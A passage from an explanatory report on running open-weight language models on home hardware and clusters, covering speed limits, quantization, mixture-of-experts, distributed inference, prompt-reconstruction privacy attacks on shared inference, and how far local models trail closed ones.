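The first three machines reached between 74% and 84% of their ceilings, and the estimate assumes the M5 Ultra will do the same. Apple says only that the M5 Ultra generates text 1.6 times as fast as the M3 Ultra, which is close to the ratio of their bandwidths.

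Poorly matched software can waste much of the bandwidth. gittensor-model-hub also ran a rival four-bit file on the RTX 5090 with a different server program and got 42.4 tokens per second, about half of that file's ceiling. The group was promoting its own file, so it had little reason to tune the rival's setup.

Even 22 tokens per second is about 1,000 words a minute, which is several times faster than most people read and fast enough for explaining a hospital letter. But many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. In gittensor-model-hub's tests, some answers hit limits of 24,000 or 32,000 tokens. Generating 24,000 tokens takes 18 minutes at 22 tokens per second and five minutes at 80.6.

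A long context lowers the maximum speed because it makes the cache larger. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, calculate that a laptop chip with a bandwidth of 400 GB/s could generate 10 to 11 tokens per second with the 38 GB model, but they leave out the cache. With 128,000 tokens of context, the chip would have to read 80 GB in total for each token, and the maximum would fall to five tokens per second.

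### How fast it can read

During prefill, the processor reads each weight once and applies it to hundreds of prompt tokens, so its arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Bartlett's RTX 3090 processed a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens per second, 35 times as fast as it generated text.

A machine's arithmetic speed sets a rough ceiling on prefill speed. Each token needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 54 billion operations for a 27-billion-weight model. Willison quotes an EXO Labs figure of 26 trillion operations per second for the M3 Ultra, which would allow about 480 tokens per second. The oMLX user measured about 400. NVIDIA's DGX Spark performs 100 trillion operations per second but has only a third of the M3 Ultra's bandwidth. It should therefore read a prompt almost four times as fast as the M3 Ultra but write the answer about a third as fast.

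Apple has since made prefill faster. The M5 Ultra has dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, and in Apple's tests it produced the first token up to 4.6 times as fast as the M3 Ultra. Faster prefill helps agents most, because they read far more text than they write.

Very long prompts are slower than this estimate suggests, because the model also compares each new token with all the earlier ones. On the RTX 5090, gittensor-model-hub measured these waits for the first token:

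| Prompt length (tokens) | Wait |
|---|---|
| 508 | 0.1 seconds |
| 61,775 | 8.5 seconds |
| 121,625 | 26 seconds |
| 242,686 | 90 seconds |

The last prompt was twice as long as the one before it but took 3.4 times as long to process. So a hospital letter gets an almost immediate response, while an agent that loads months of email makes its owner wait a minute and a half. If the program keeps the cache, this wait happens only once.

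### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantization saves memory and also speeds up decode, because smaller weights take less time to read. A four-bit number can take only 16 different values, too few to represent all of a model's weights well, so quantized formats divide the weights into small groups and store a scale factor for each group. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses groups of 16 with an 8-bit scale, or 4.5 bits per weight. Makers of quantized files also leave sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. gittensor-model-hub did this with the image-reading part and the first and last steps of text processing, which is partly why its file takes up 18.8 GB instead of 13.5 GB.

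Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized versions of open-weight models, lists the total memory that two Qwen 3.6 models need:

| Model | 3 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 15 GB | 18 GB | 24 GB | 30 GB | 55 GB |
| 35B-A3B | 17 GB | 23 GB | 30 GB | 38 GB | 70 GB |

Storing weights in fewer bits introduces a rounding error in each one. Bartlett calls the loss at four bits small, and Vinjam and Narukulla cite GPTQ, a method that reaches three or four bits with negligible loss. But quick comparisons by people who publish quantized files may not reveal how much a model has lost. gittensor-model-hub tested its own four-bit file and Unsloth's on 60 questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge, and each got 45 right. The test didn't include the 16-bit original, so it doesn't show how either file compares with it. It was also too small to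 detect a loss of a few percentage points. A clinic that plans to rely on a four-bit model should compare it with an eight-bit version on its own documents.

People accept this loss because the memory they save can hold a larger model. In Apple's tests on a 24 GB laptop, a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits used about as much memory as one with 30 billion at 4 bits.

Some developers compress the weights further. In the ternary model Bonsai 2 27B, every weight is −1, 0 or +1, which takes about two bits to store. The model's file is under 7 GiB, and it generated 77.6 tokens per second on Bartlett's RTX 3090, compared with 42.1 for a four-bit Qwen 3.8 27B.

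### Using only some of the weights

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small blocks of weights, called experts, and a selector that picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts and uses nine for each token. The "A3B" in its name means about 3 billion weights are active per token. Alibaba released the weights in early December 2026 and designed the model for local use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

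This makes decode much faster, because the processor skips the experts a token doesn't use. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B generated 156 to 184 tokens per second on Bartlett's RTX 3090, about four times as many as a "dense" model of 27 billion weights, which uses every weight for every token. Prefill is also faster, because it requires less arithmetic.

These models run far below the speed that the ceiling formula gives. At about five bits each, 3 billion weights take up roughly 1.9 GB, which puts the RTX 3090's ceiling at almost 500 tokens per second. The card reaches only about a third of that, probably because choosing experts and other small steps take up much of the time.

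All the experts still have to be in memory, so at four bits the 35B-A3B model needs 5 GB more than the dense 27B one. The design therefore suits machines with plenty of fairly slow memory, such as laptops and the DGX Spark.

### Shrinking the cache

Developers can save memory by reducing any of three terms in the cache formula: the number of key-value heads, the number of layers that keep the whole text, or the bytes per number.

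Muse Glimmer does the first two. Sixteen query heads (the units that look up earlier text) share one key-value head, which Hugging Face says makes the cache 16 times smaller. Only 13 of the model's 52 layers keep keys and values for all tokens in the text, and the other 39 keep them for only the latest 2,048. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the layers together store about 1.7 million sets of keys and values instead of 6.7 million, which cuts the cache to about a quarter. With the shared heads as well, the cache is about 60 times smaller than in a model with neither feature.

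Most layers then cannot look up older text directly and depend on the 13 full-attention layers to carry relevant information forward. Qwen4-35B-A3B also uses methods that need less computation, which TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) describes as a mixture of linear and sparse attention. Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size summary, and sparse attention looks up only selected parts of the text. Both can miss details that full attention would find.

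Quantizing the cache is simpler. gittensor-model-hub stores it at 8 bits per number instead of 16, so the RTX 5090 has room for about 276,000 tokens alongside the weights. With the larger rival weights file, only 77,000 fit. A few extra gigabytes of weights can therefore limit an agent to reading part of an archive instead of all of it.

### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding gets more than one token from each reading of the weights. A small, fast program called a drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass, as it would process a short prompt. It accepts guesses up to the first wrong one and supplies the next token itself. If only the first two of four guesses are right, the model produces three tokens in roughly the time it would take to produce one. The main model still determines every token, so answer quality stays the same.

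vLLM (2026), the developers of a widely used inference program, distinguish separately trained drafters from multi-token prediction (MTP), in which the model comes with its own component for guessing ahead. gittensor-model-hub tested both on the RTX 5090. Qwen's own MTP raised decode from 81.6 to 136.9 tokens per second, and a drafter trained for that particular file raised it to 155.8.

The gain depends on how predictable the text is. With gittensor-model-hub's drafter, each pass produced an average of 4.4 tokens for mathematics and 2.3 for following written instructions. The drafter does not shorten prefill, and it takes up memory, which cut the longest context on the 32 GB card from 262,000 tokens to about 116,000.

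Guessing ahead can slow a model down. Bartlett cites a test in which a small draft model made a 27-billion-weight model slower. In InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, Bartlett found that MTP reduced Qwen4's speed on the RTX 3090 by 2% to 18%. A likely reason is that different guessed tokens need different experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so checking several at once means reading more weights. On Apple's M5, however, MTP made the same model 22% faster, according to oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a Japanese summary of a post by the Qwen team. Because the effect varies with hardware, owners have to test it on their own machines.

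### Borrowing slower memory

When a model doesn't fit on the GPU, some of its weights can stay in the computer's ordinary memory or on its disk. This is called offloading, and it usually makes the model much slower. Ordinary desktop memory delivers under 100 GB/s, so a 17 GB dense model held there could generate at most about five tokens per second. A fast solid-state disk reads about 7 GB/s, so the same model held there would take more than two seconds per token.

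Mixture-of-experts models slow down less when weights are kept in ordinary memory, because each token needs only a small part of them. Bartlett's RTX 3090 computer wrote 126.6 tokens per second with Qwen4's experts on the card, and 41.6 with all of them in ordinary memory, using only 3.5 GiB on the card. Prefill slowed more, from about 4,600 tokens per second to about 600. The smaller RTX 3060, with 12 GB, wrote 33.7 tokens per second with the experts of 24 layers in ordinary memory. People can therefore use this model on a modest gaming PC, as long as they don't often give it long documents.

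Qwen4 also has a part that its developers designed for offloading. Besides its 35 billion ordinary weights, it has a lookup table of about 20 billion numbers that represent common pairs and triples of words. The model needs only a few rows for each token, so the table can stay on the disk. InsiderLLM found that reading it from there reduced writing speed by only about 2% compared with keeping it in ordinary memory. Forcing the table onto the GPU cut the speed of the smallest version from 138.8 tokens per second to 2.25.

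The table makes the model's name misleading for buyers, because the four-bit download is 35 GB, compared with 22 GB for the previous 35B model. But with the table on disk, Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* gives a size of 20.5 to 24.7 GB at four bits and recommends one of the smaller four-bit files for a 24 GB machine.

### Why data centres get more from the same weights

A person at home usually sends one request at a time, so the processor reads gigabytes of weights to produce a single token. A data centre handles many requests together. It reads the weights once and uses them to write the next token for every user in the batch. If the weights take up W bytes and each of n users has a cache of C bytes, then

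total tokens per second ≤ n × bandwidth ÷ (W + n × C)

While the caches are small compared with the weights, doubling the number of users almost doubles the total output. The gains shrink as the caches grow or the processor reaches its maximum arithmetic speed. In Bartlett's figures, the RTX 3090 processes 35 times as many tokens per second in prefill as in decode, so it could in principle serve roughly 35 short requests at once before arithmetic speed became the limit.

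Batching also raises total output on home hardware. On the RTX 5090, gittensor-model-hub ran 16 requests at once and got 1,029 tokens per second in total, 13 times the output of a single request. Each request still got 68 tokens per second. A small office could therefore share one gaming GPU with little loss of speed, though its users would also share the cache. With 16 people working at once, each would have room for about 17,000 tokens, enough for letters but not for a large archive. The M3 Ultra gained less from batching, as four simultaneous requests only doubled its output.

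A data centre has more memory for caches and enough customers to keep the batches full. oaoage reports that one H200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, running Qwen4-35B-A3B generated about 330 tokens per second for a single request and about 2,660 in total for 64 simultaneous requests. Each of the 64 users got about 42 tokens per second, a third of what Bartlett got as the only user of a six-year-old gaming card.

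The data centre's advantage is therefore mainly cost, because one expensive GPU serves dozens of people, while a private machine sits idle much of the day unless its owner keeps agents running. Speculative decoding can add to this advantage. In SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Speculative Decoding*, one such method, multi-token prediction (MTP), almost tripled the output of a server GPU at the same speed per user.

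### What people can buy

The table compares five kinds of machine as of December 2026. The sixth column applies the decode formula to a four-bit dense model of 18.8 GB. Prices are approximate US launch prices, except for the Mac Studio's, which is from November. The phone's figures are typical of recent phones.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Price | Ceiling, dense 27B | Runs well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
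| Phone | 8–12 GB | 50–80 GB/s | A few watts | $600–1,200 | Does not fit | Gemma 4, 2.5 GB version |
| Laptop (Apple M5) | 24–32 GB | 153 GB/s | 70 W charger | $1,800–2,000 | 8 tokens/s | Qwen4 35B-A3B, 4 bits |
| Gaming GPU (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 575 W, card only | $2,000, card only | 96 tokens/s | Qwen 3.8 27B, 4 bits |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 240 W supply | $4,000 | 15 tokens/s | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B |
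| Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) | 256 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 300 W peak | $12,300 | 64 tokens/s | Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next, 6 bits |

These prices may be out of date. A shortage of memory chips led NVIDIA to introduce a DGX Spark with only 64 GB, and Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* gives a wait of 13 to 15 weeks for the Mac.

A machine with more memory is not always faster. The DGX Spark has four times as much memory as the RTX 5090 but could write only about 15 tokens per second with the dense model. It is much faster with a mixture-of-experts model. vLLM's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* reports 97.7 tokens per second and a prefill speed of 6,265 tokens per second on the Spark's chip.

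Expensive laptops come much closer to desktop machines. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) compares Apple's M5 Max laptop chip, with 128 GB of memory, to the RTX Pro 6000, a 96 GB workstation GPU. Both ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The laptop chip generated 88 tokens per second with a short context and 65 with 32,000 tokens, and the GPU was 2.5 to 2.8 times as fast. That roughly matches the ratio of their memory bandwidths, which are about 600 and 1,800 GB/s according to Tokenfeed, a news aggregator. In the tests Tokenfeed describes, the laptop ran for days at over 80°C, with a noisy fan.

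Results from ordinary laptops are less consistent. RigBase's *Mac and MacBook local AI* (2026) collects user-reported speeds. Its best result for Qwen4 on a basic M5 is 20.9 tokens per second, while the older M4 got 44.4 despite having less bandwidth. The M4 used a three-bit version, but that alone can't explain the difference. These reports appeared within days of the model's release, so differences in software and settings probably account for much of the gap.

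The Mac Studio's main advantage is that it can hold larger models. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) records 96.5 tokens per second for Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next, the model family behind Viticci's personal assistants, with 128,000 tokens of context and 156 GB of memory in use. Another RigBase entry shows DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compressed to about two bits per weight, running on the same kind of machine at 28 to 114 tokens per second for contexts between 1,000 and 195,000 tokens.

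Even the largest Mac Studio, with 512 GB of memory, cannot hold every open-weight model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and takes up about 493 GB at four bits. Inference needs additional memory, so the model did not fit on one machine and Apple's engineers had to split it across several.

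## Splitting one model across several machines

Linking machines adds memory, which is why Apple's engineers did it for Muse Spark Open. Whether it also adds speed depends on how the machines divide the work and how quickly they can exchange messages.

### What crosses the network

A model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which each layer updates and passes to the next. In the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, the list has 8,192 numbers and takes up 16 KiB. Linked machines exchange little besides these intermediate values. Each machine keeps the weights and KV cache for its own part of the model.

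In pipeline parallelism, each machine runs its layers and sends the output to the next machine. The last machine chooses the next token and sends it back to the first, so four machines exchange four small messages per token. With one user, only one machine works at a time, because each needs the previous one's output and the first cannot start a new token until the last has finished the old one. The machines read their shares of the active weights one after another, so the answer comes no faster than from a single machine with enough memory. With several users, the machines can work on different requests at once, which raises total output.

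In tensor parallelism, each machine holds a slice of every layer and computes a partial result. The machines have to exchange these results and add them together before they can continue, usually twice per layer, or 160 times per token in a model with 80 layers. With four machines, each reads only a quarter of the weights, but all four have to wait at every exchange.

The time per token is roughly

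pipeline: W ÷ B + N × (d + m ÷ R)

tensor: W ÷ (N × B) + 2 × L × (d + m ÷ R)

where W is the number of bytes of weights read per token, B the memory bandwidth of each machine, N the number of machines and L the number of layers. Each message has a fixed delay d (the latency), a size m and a link speed R. For small messages, the latency matters far more than the link speed.

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) reduces latency by letting one machine write straight into another's memory, bypassing most of the operating system's network software. In late 2025, Apple added it to Macs linked by Thunderbolt 5 cables. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, reports a latency of under 50 microseconds with RDMA and 300 without it.

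The table applies the formulas to the 70-billion-weight model at four bits (38 GB) on four machines that each read 400 GB per second. It uses assumed latencies of 300 microseconds for Ethernet, the same as for Thunderbolt without RDMA, and 3 milliseconds for Wi-Fi, though real Wi-Fi latency varies a good deal.

| Link | Latency | Pipeline | Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one machine) | – | 10.5 tokens/s | 10.5 tokens/s |
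| Wi-Fi, 300 Mbit/s | 3 ms | 9.2 tokens/s | 1.7 tokens/s |
| Ethernet, 10 Gbit/s | 0.3 ms | 10.4 tokens/s | 13.5 tokens/s |
| Thunderbolt 5 with RDMA, 50 Gbit/s | 0.05 ms | 10.5 tokens/s | 31 tokens/s |

A pipeline runs at almost the same speed on any of these links. Tensor parallelism triples the speed over Thunderbolt with RDMA, but over Wi-Fi it is six times slower than a single machine. Real speeds are lower because the formulas leave out the cache, the arithmetic and the extra messages that four machines need to combine their results.

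During prefill the messages are much larger, because the machines exchange a list for every token in the prompt. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, each exchange carries 134 MB. Tensor parallelism would send 21 GB in total, which would take about three and a half seconds over Thunderbolt and more than nine minutes over Wi-Fi. A four-machine pipeline would need only three transfers of 134 MB, which would take about 11 seconds over Wi-Fi.

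Tests on real machines broadly agree with this. Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* shows four M3 Ultra Macs with tensor parallelism running Qwen 3.6 27B nearly three times as fast as one. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that RDMA raised the speed of Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, from 5 to 25 tokens per second.

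### Petals and its volunteers

On the internet, a message can easily take 50 milliseconds to arrive. At that latency, the 160 exchanges needed for each token would take eight seconds, so a network of distant volunteers has to use a pipeline. Petals, which launched in 2022, ran BLOOM this way and later Meta's Llama 2 70B.

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which volunteers' servers each hold some of a model's layers. The user's computer converts tokens into numbers and back, which requires less than 3% of BLOOM's weights. Each server announces which layers it has and how fast it runs them, and a new server takes on the layers where it would most improve the network's total speed. The user's computer measures the delay to each server and picks the fastest chain of servers.

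Volunteers can switch off their machines at any time, and a server that leaves takes its KV cache with it. The user's computer therefore keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage of the pipeline. When a server disappears, another one with the same layers rebuilds the cache from this copy. Borzunov and colleagues tested the method on a small version of BLOOM with 1,024 tokens and a 1-in-1,000 chance that any transfer would fail. Petals managed 7.8 steps per second, compared with 0.5 for a system that started again after each failure. (A step produces one token.)

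They also ran Llama 2 70B on three servers, each with a 16 GB GPU. It generated 2.29 tokens per second when a message and its reply took under 5 milliseconds, and 1.57 when they took 100 milliseconds. The longer delay added about 200 milliseconds per token, which matches the pipeline formula for four messages of about 50 milliseconds each. Cutting the connection speed from 1,000 to 100 megabits per second did not change the generation rate.

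In a more realistic test, 14 servers in Europe and North America ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens per second. This was slow, but almost five times the theoretical maximum speed of a single GPU that has to fetch most of the weights from the computer's ordinary memory.

That comparison made sense in 2023, when few people could fit a strong model on one machine. A gaming GPU can now run a model of 27 billion weights at about 80 tokens per second, so people have much less reason to use a swarm of volunteers. A swarm might still appeal to someone who needs a particular very large model and can wait for the answer.

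### Prima.cpp and the devices already at home

A household may have a couple of laptops, a desktop computer and a phone, all connected by Wi-Fi. The combined memory that other programs leave free on these devices is often too small for a 70-billion-weight model. Prima.cpp, an extension of llama.cpp, keeps the weights on the devices' disks and loads layers into memory as needed.

Loading from disk is slow, so a device should fetch its next layers while the others are working. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMA.CPP*, found that fetching early gains nothing in an ordinary pipeline if a device's share of the model is larger than its free memory. The layers it loads last push out the ones it loaded first, and it has to load those again when its turn comes.

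One solution is to arrange the devices in a ring and send each token around it several times. For example, six devices can run a 36-layer model in three rounds, with each device handling two layers per round. While a device waits for its turn, it loads only the next two layers, which fit in memory. This takes 18 messages per token instead of the six needed for a single round. At 3 milliseconds each, the extra messages add about 36 milliseconds, which is small compared with the time saved on loading.

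Giving every device the same number of layers would waste the faster ones. Prima.cpp's scheduler, Halda, first measures each device's processor, memory, disk and network connection. It also takes account of the operating system, because macOS clears memory more aggressively than Linux and so has to reload more. Halda then chooses how many layers each device handles per round and how many of those run on its GPU. If device i handles wᵢ layers per round and each token makes k rounds, then

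k × (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M) = L

where M is the number of devices and L the number of layers in the model.

A device's predicted speed depends on whether it will run out of memory, which depends on how many layers it gets. Halda therefore starts with a guess based on each device's memory. It finds the fastest assignment for every possible number of rounds, checks which devices would run out of memory, and repeats the calculation until the set of those devices stops changing. The number of rounds must divide L evenly, so there are only a few to try.

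The ICLR 2026 version of *Prima.cpp* reports 674 milliseconds per token, or about 1.5 tokens per second, for a 70-billion-weight model on four home devices. Llama.cpp and two other systems for linking home devices, exo and dllama, took 5 to 17 times as long per token.

This is impressive for hardware that many households already own, but it is still slow. At 1.5 tokens per second, the model produces under 70 words a minute, so Li and colleagues are generous in comparing speeds like this to an audiobook, which is usually read at about 150. A reasoning model that writes 24,000 tokens before it answers would take four and a half hours before starting its answer. The system also ran a 32-billion-weight model with speculative decoding at 26 tokens per second, which is comfortable to use, although a model of that size can fit on one gaming GPU at four bits.

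### exo and llama.cpp on several Macs

llama.cpp has a remote mode that spreads a model's layers over several machines. exo, from EXO Labs, makes the setup easier. The owner connects the machines, opens exo on each one and downloads a model. exo also supports RDMA.

Geerling compared the two programs in December 2025 on four M3 Ultra Macs that Apple had lent for testing. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* gives the results for Qwen3 235B, a mixture-of-experts model. When Geerling added a second Mac, llama.cpp slowed from 20.4 to 17.2 tokens per second, while exo sped up from 19.5 to 26.2. With all four Macs, exo reached 32. llama.cpp's remote mode is therefore useful when a model doesn't fit on one machine, but it usually doesn't make the model faster.

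Geerling also found the cluster awkward to manage. The software was prerelease, and sometimes all four Macs needed a restart. There were no Thunderbolt 5 switches, so every Mac had to be cabled to every other one, which took six cables at up to $70 each. The Macs cost almost $40,000 in total, and Geerling could not justify buying them.

### Muse Spark Open on two or four Macs

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, and Apple published its test results the same day. The model has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes two M5 Ultra Macs behaving "like one supercomputer with a terabyte of unified memory". Meta tested the model as an agent that ran entirely on the owner's hardware. The agent fixed bugs and added features in an iPhone app,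 and found and cropped the best moments in video footage.

Apple ran the model as a pipeline on two Macs, and with tensor parallelism on two and four Macs. On four Macs with a context of 8,192 tokens, the model generated just over 36 tokens per second.

At four bits, the model takes up 493 GB, or about 0.6 bytes per weight, so its active weights should take up about 25 GB. The bandwidth formula then gives a ceiling of about 47 tokens per second for one M5 Ultra, which reads 1,200 GB per second, and the same ceiling applies to a pipeline of several machines. For four machines reading at once, the ceiling is about 189 tokens per second, and the measured speed is only a fifth of that.

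The machines spend about 28 milliseconds on each token, but four of them could read 25 GB in just over 5 milliseconds. Communication probably accounts for part of the difference, since every 100 exchanges at 50 microseconds each add 5 milliseconds. The machines also have to choose experts, read the cache and carry out many small steps that don't run four times faster on four machines. Even without a network, the RTX 3090 reached only about a third of its ceiling with a much smaller mixture-of-experts model.

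The 25 GB estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that the active weights average as many bits as the rest. Fernandez (2026), in *Muse Spark Open*, reports that each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. If this is true of the whole model, about 17 billion weights must lie outside the experts and be active for every token. People who quantize models often keep such weights at higher precision. At 16 bits, these weights would take up 34 GB, each token would need about 48 GB in total, and the ceiling for four machines would fall to about 100 tokens per second. Apple's result would then be over a third of the ceiling, in line with the RTX 3090's.

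Few individuals will be able to afford such a cluster. Two Macs are enough only if each has 512 GB of memory. *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* (Voorhees, 2026) reported in October that Apple planned to release that version at the end of the year and had not announced a price. Four of the 256 GB machines could also hold the model and would cost about $49,000 at November's price. At full load, four Macs might draw about 1,200 watts, less than many electric kettles, so a small firm could run them from an ordinary wall socket.

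### Reconstructing a prompt from intermediate values

The machines in a cluster pass each other lists of numbers instead of words, but researchers have shown that a machine holding only the middle layers can often reconstruct the prompt from these numbers.

Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, built a private copy of a Petals network and played a curious volunteer. The volunteer runs its layers correctly, so nobody notices anything wrong. It also sends its own texts through the network as an ordinary customer and records the lists of numbers that reach its server. It then uses these examples to train a small program to recognise which token produced each list.

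This works because the list for each position depends mainly on the token at that position. Changing "dog" to "cat" in a sentence changes the list for that word much more than the lists for later words. Lists for the same token therefore form clusters, which the program learns to tell apart.

With unlimited practice texts, the attack recovered over 90% of tokens in most tests. When the volunteer could send only a few texts and had no sample data, the attack usually recovered more than half. Luo and colleagues consider 40% enough to reveal the main ideas of a prompt. The early layers were the most exposed, because the clusters spread out and overlap in later ones. The tests used small language models, with fewer than 4 billion weights.

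Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) attacked larger models and deeper layers in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They assumed the attacker has the weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model. The attacker starts with a random input, runs it through the layers and keeps adjusting it until the result matches the intercepted numbers. They recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation almost completely from the middle layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. Someone who runs the middle layers for the patient with the hospital letter could probably read most of the letter.

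Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, conclude that even the last-layer values of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, are as sensitive as the original text. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) describes an attack in which a participant who hosts a block of layers reconstructs other people's private images, so sending a letter as a photo wouldn't protect it.

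### Attempts to hide the intermediate values

Encrypting the connections protects the data from eavesdroppers but not from the participants, who need the unencrypted values to run their layers. Dong and colleagues' results show that it isn't enough for a user to run the first few layers at home and send out only the values from deeper in the model.

They also tested four ways of blurring the values, including coarser rounding and random noise. None of them stopped an attacker who didn't have the weights unless it also made the model's answers much worse. The next layers need the same information that the attacker uses, so it is hard to remove that information without harming the answers.

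*PermLLM* (2024), a design for private inference between a user and a model's owner, takes another approach and randomly reorders some intermediate values before the other party sees them. There are more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orders, far too many to try, but the paper concedes that the method is not provably secure.

An attacker may not have to try every order. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) breaks KV-Cloak, a different system that shuffles blocks of the KV cache. The attacker submits a text that repeats a single token, which produces entries so similar that rearranging them changes very little. In a block of 16 entries, this can reduce about 21 trillion orders to as few as 16 distinguishable cases. After this one test, the attack recovered every token in other prompts, though not their order, on eleven models with up to 32 billion weights. It then reconstructed text close in meaning to the original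 and identified sensitive values, such as names or numbers, 97.5% of the time. The attack doesn't break PermLLM, but it shows that a huge number of possible orders is weak evidence of security.

The cryptographic methods described earlier would give much stronger protection, but they are still far too slow for models of this size. For now, anyone who splits a model among other people's machines should assume that those people can read the prompt.

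### Machines that return false results

A dishonest participant can also change the answer. One who is paid per request could save computation by quantizing the weights more heavily than promised or by skipping layers. A malicious one could alter the values to change what the model writes, which is especially dangerous if the model is an agent that can send email or run commands.

In Petals, each server sends its output to both the next server and the user's computer, and the two recipients can compare hashes to check that they received the same numbers. This exposes a server that sends them different results, but not one that sends both the same wrong result.

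*VeriLLM* (2025) proposes a way to catch participants who cheat. Each participant publishes a hash that commits it to the intermediate values it computed, so it can't change them afterwards. A random draw then decides which parts others will check, and a blockchain settles disputes. Different kinds of GPU round numbers slightly differently, so the check has to accept small discrepancies while still detecting quantization, skipped layers and forged outputs. According to the paper, the check detects these with high probability and adds about 1% to the computation.

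Public checking can compromise privacy, because a checker who repeats part of a calculation needs the values that went into it, and these can reveal the prompt. It is therefore better suited to a swarm that answers questions that aren't sensitive than to one that reads medical letters.

### A cluster with one owner and a swarm of strangers

When one person owns all the machines, the second Mac's ability to reconstruct the text given to the first hardly matters. The owner has no reason to exploit this, and the intermediate values can stay on cables a metre long. But the owner has to secure every machine, because an intruder who takes over any one of them may be able to read every prompt that passes through the cluster.

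When strangers volunteer their machines to run a model together, every volunteer in the chain that processes a user's text might be able to read it. The user's computer chooses the chain for speed, and the user normally cannot tell which volunteers would try to read the text.

Fine-tuning in Petals has a similar weakness. A clinic that adapted a model this way would keep the newly trained weights on its own computer, but the letters it trains on would still pass through the volunteers' servers as intermediate values, exposing patients' information.

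Groups whose members know each other fall between these extremes. Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023) points out that a company can set up a private swarm on its own machines. Several hospitals could do the same, but each could read letters about the others' patients, so they would need the same contracts and permissions as for sharing the letters directly.

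## How capable the models are that run at home

An office with a cluster can run almost any open-weight model, but most people will use whatever fits on one machine. Even the largest open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Models that fit on a single gaming GPU trail by more, because the best open-weight models are far too big to run on one. People often confuse these two gaps when they make claims about local AI.

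### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is for open-weight models of any size. It is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. They counted a closed model as clearly better if it came out ahead in more than 95% of simulated repeats of the scoring. If they had required the open model to score higher outright, the lag would have been six months.

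Four months is therefore a low estimate of how far open models lag. The average gap in ability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months, so open models do not seem to be catching up.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this, but open models can reach a given level sooner while the best closed models stay just as far ahead. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each, by which time closed models had improved. Open models took about half as long in each new era. They took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, and in the current era of agents, the open model Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

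The lag also depends on the skill. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills. In September, the lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

All these figures are measured from the day a closed model became available, so they leave out the part of the gap that came before release. The public could not use a model of the same class as Mythos Preview until June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, Anthropic had it for 114 days before that release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it. Someone choosing between a local model and a cloud service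 can ignore this delay, because nobody can rent an unreleased model. It matters more to anyone who wants to know what the leading companies can already do.

### How far one gaming GPU trails

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on a single gaming GPU matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The researchers calculated that, with four-bit weights and a context of 8,000 tokens, the largest model that would fit had 28 billion weights on NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090. They then fitted one trend line to the best scores of models small enough to fit and another to the best scores overall, and measured how many months apart the lines were.

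| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice knowledge | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

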